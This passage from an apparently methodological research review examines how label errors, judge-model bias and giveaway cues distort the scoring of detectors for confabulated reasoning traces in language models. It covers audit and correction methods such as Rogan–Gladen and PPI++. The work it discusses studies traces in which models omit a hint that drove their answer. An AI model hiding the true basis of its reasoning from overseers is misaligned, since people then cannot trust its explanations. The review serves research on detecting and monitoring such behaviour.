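The judge's labels also exaggerated differences between detectors. The judge with three examples beat the fine-tuned model by 0.03 on the annotators' labels, but by 0.22 on the judge's own labels. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports the same pattern in simulated medical tests, where an imperfect reference strongly biased the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's did not. Comparing a judge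 model with a probe is therefore especially risky if another judge model supplied the labels.

The annotators' final labels are not perfect either. In training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when three people labelled the same answer independently, their agreement had a kappa of 0.46. Chen and colleagues combined up to six votes per answer, which should have removed many errors, but some of the detectors' apparent mistakes are probably still label errors.

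Noisy training labels did much less damage than noisy test labels. The fine-tuned model's F1 on the annotators' final labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and the scores of the judges that saw only a few labelled examples hardly changed. Random flips lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 slightly more than the other kinds of noise did. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that, unlike random errors, errors that depend on the answer significantly harm detection.

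### Correct labels that a cue gives away

A detector's score can also be misleading when every label is correct. The hallucinated answers in HaluEval, another dataset that Chen and colleagues used, come from a model told to write them. A fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on that dataset, but 0.663 on Trivia+ and 0.671 on RAGTruth, where models made errors without being told to. The near-perfect score probably reflects a difference in style between answers written to be wrong and ordinary answers.

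Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied an extreme case. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three sets, which test deduction, generalisation from observed patterns, and choosing the best explanation for some observations. Probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. On its own, this would look like strong evidence that the model represents the three types differently.

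But each type came from a single question set, so a probe could succeed by recognising the set. The sets differ in vocabulary and subject, and one offers two options per question while the others offer four. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove the parts of the activations that could be predicted from the question set, the number of options and the response length. The probes' accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

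That conclusion goes too far, because each question set in this experiment represents one type of reasoning. Removing everything predictable from the set therefore also removes any linear sign of the reasoning type, and accuracy would have fallen to about chance whatever information the probes had been using. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a test that removes only length and the number of options to future work. The probes were still almost perfect when only the two sets with four options were used, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

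They also tried to change the model's reasoning by shifting its activations from the average for one type toward the average for another. This corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers they tried it on, while random shifts of the same size corrected 31.7%. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.286), but with at most 15 questions, the test could have missed a real effect.

The study does show that the original 100% result was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning. A probe for confabulation would face the same objection if all the confabulated traces came from one set of questions, or one style of prompt, and all the genuine traces from another. Statistical adjustment can't separate two variables that never vary independently, so researchers would have to collect both kinds of trace from each source.

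### Auditing a sample of the labels

Researchers need to know *a* and *b* to use the noise formula in reverse. Menon and colleagues point out that noisy labels alone don't determine these rates without further assumptions. Researchers can estimate the rates directly by rechecking a random sample of the outputs given each label with a more reliable method.

Suppose a detector has a measured AUROC of 0.78, and an audit of 100 outputs with each label finds that 20 "confabulated" labels and 10 "genuine" labels are wrong. The corrected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.28 / 0.7, or 0.90. But with samples of this size, the two error rates, *a* and *b*, could easily sum to anything from 0.2 to 0.4, so the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.97. Uncertainty in the 0.78 would widen that range.

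The correction also assumes that the label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Researchers can check this by taking the outputs that the audit finds to be genuine and comparing the scores of those that were mislabelled with the scores of the rest. If the mislabelled ones score higher, the detector is probably responding to something that misled the labeller. Researchers can then calculate the AUROC from the audited outputs alone, which is less precise but doesn't need the assumption.

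If researchers recheck only the outputs on which the detector and the label disagree, every corrected label will raise the detector's score, and mistakes that the detector and the label share will go unnoticed.

An audit checks labels against a more reliable method, so its accuracy depends on that method. If the labels come from one run with a hint and one without, researchers could rerun a sample of questions 100 times each way, as Macar and colleagues did, and find many of the cases where the answer switched by chance. No such method is readily available for checking annotators' labels, because a second reader sees only the same text.

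### Correcting rates for known errors

Sometimes researchers want to know how often a model confabulates, not how well a detector works. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the test's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears):

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

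The labeller who was right about 90% of each class flagged 180 of 1,000 outputs. The formula gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 10%, which is the true rate. It doesn't show which 90 of the 180 flags are wrong, but researchers can use the rate to calculate *a* and *b* for the noise formula.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to judge models and adds a confidence interval and a plan for dividing up the human labelling. The correction assumes that the judge errs as often on the full set as on the outputs that people checked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, researchers measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Among the 164, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper states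 the assumption, but 164 pairs can't establish that it holds for the rest.

The formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The formula divides any error in the flagged share by *J*. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used to find acknowledgements of hints had 31% sensitivity and 89% specificity, so its *J* was about 0.2. An error of 2 percentage points in the share it flagged would become about 10 points in the corrected rate.

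The problem is worse when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models that check AI agents handling transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no failures. Either the batch contained no failures or the judge couldn't recognise them, and the formula can't be used to determine which without human labels.

Comparisons between models are more sensitive to label errors than estimates for a single model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models grade answers to exam questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

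| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Correcting for judge errors with the same error rates for both models therefore made the estimate worse than no correction, and ranked the wrong model higher with apparent certainty. Using separate error rates removed that false certainty, but left an interval too wide to be useful.

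PPI++, a more recent method, starts from the rate that people found in a labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find 10% of a sample confabulated, while the judge flags 17% of the sample and 19% of the full set. If the judge has a weight of one half, the method adds half of that two-point difference to the 10%, for an estimate of 11%. The weight falls toward zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead. PPI++ also needs human labels for each model. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for every model and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models.

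A study that compares how often two models confabulate would run the same risk. If one model's writing style makes its omissions easier to spot, that model could look less honest only because a judge misses fewer of them.

All of these corrections need an error estimate that doesn't depend on the judge. Medical researchers have also developed methods for correcting a new test's measured accuracy when the reference is imperfect, which is closer to the problem of scoring a detector. In simulations, *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the methods it compared did poorly when the test and the reference tended to make the same mistakes.

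### Looking for the cues themselves

Researchers can test for a suspected cue by building a detector that uses only that cue. Seo and colleagues gave only the question to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and little knowledge of its own. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the encoder predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.826. A probe on Llama's activations reached 0.888, so most of the probe's apparent success could be achieved from the question alone. Kazei's question-only baselines for ConfabQA led to a similar conclusion about predicting correctness.

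Seo and colleagues then divided ParaRel so that the training and test questions covered different subjects. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.703, but the question-only score fell more, to 0.576. This widened the probe's lead from about 0.06 to 0.13, which is better evidence of a signal from the model even though the probe's overall score was lower.

This lead measures the model's own contribution only if the small encoder extracts everything useful from the question. A larger model might identify a subject as obscure from its name, in which case some of the probe's lead would still come from the question. The lead could also understate the model's contribution, because the probe might detect real signs of ignorance that happen to coincide with difficult questions. A high-scoring baseline therefore shows that the cue could explain a detector's score, but not that the detector relies on it. For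 reasoning traces, useful baselines would include the trace's length and, as on FaithCoT-Bench, whether the answer is wrong.

Reporting a detector's scores against several label criteria provides another kind of check. A detector that scores 0.85 against labels based on omitted hints and 0.55 against annotators' labels may be useful, but probably not as a general detector of confabulation. Similar scores are more reassuring if the criteria don't share the same errors. Two judge models that read the same text are a poor pair because they can share errors.

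Merging the criteria into one label can hide the problem. In the typhoid example, the new test that seemed to detect 96% of infections appeared to detect only 53.2% when judged against a reference that combined two tests. The true figure was 80%. Keeping only the outputs on which all criteria agree tends to remove the hard ones.

The most demanding check is to train a detector on one kind of label and test it on another, as Angdembay and colleagues did. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors based on models' activations did little better than guessing outside the data they were trained on. Such a failure can come from the detector, or from new labels that are noisy or describe something else. Success is informative only if the two sets of labels don't share a cue. For example, if long traces are more often labelled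 confabulated in both sets, a detector that measures length will pass the check.

### Errors in the definition

None of these remedies fixes a definition that doesn't capture confabulation. Suppose researchers label 100 traces confabulated because they omit a hint that changed the answer, but 40 of them are merely incomplete. Auditors who apply the same definition will estimate *a* at zero, although it is 0.4 under the label's intended meaning.

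If all the traces labelled genuine mention the hint and really are genuine, a perfect detector of confabulation will score 0.80, while a simple search for mentions of the hint will score 1. Correcting for label noise changes neither score, because the labels contain no noise under the researchers' definition. Likewise, the Rogan–Gladen formula can accurately estimate how many traces omit the hint, but not how many are confabulated.

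Comparing several criteria may show that they give different labels to those 40 traces, but it doesn't show which criterion is right. A baseline can rule out trace length as the explanation for a detector's success without showing that the detector responds to confabulation.
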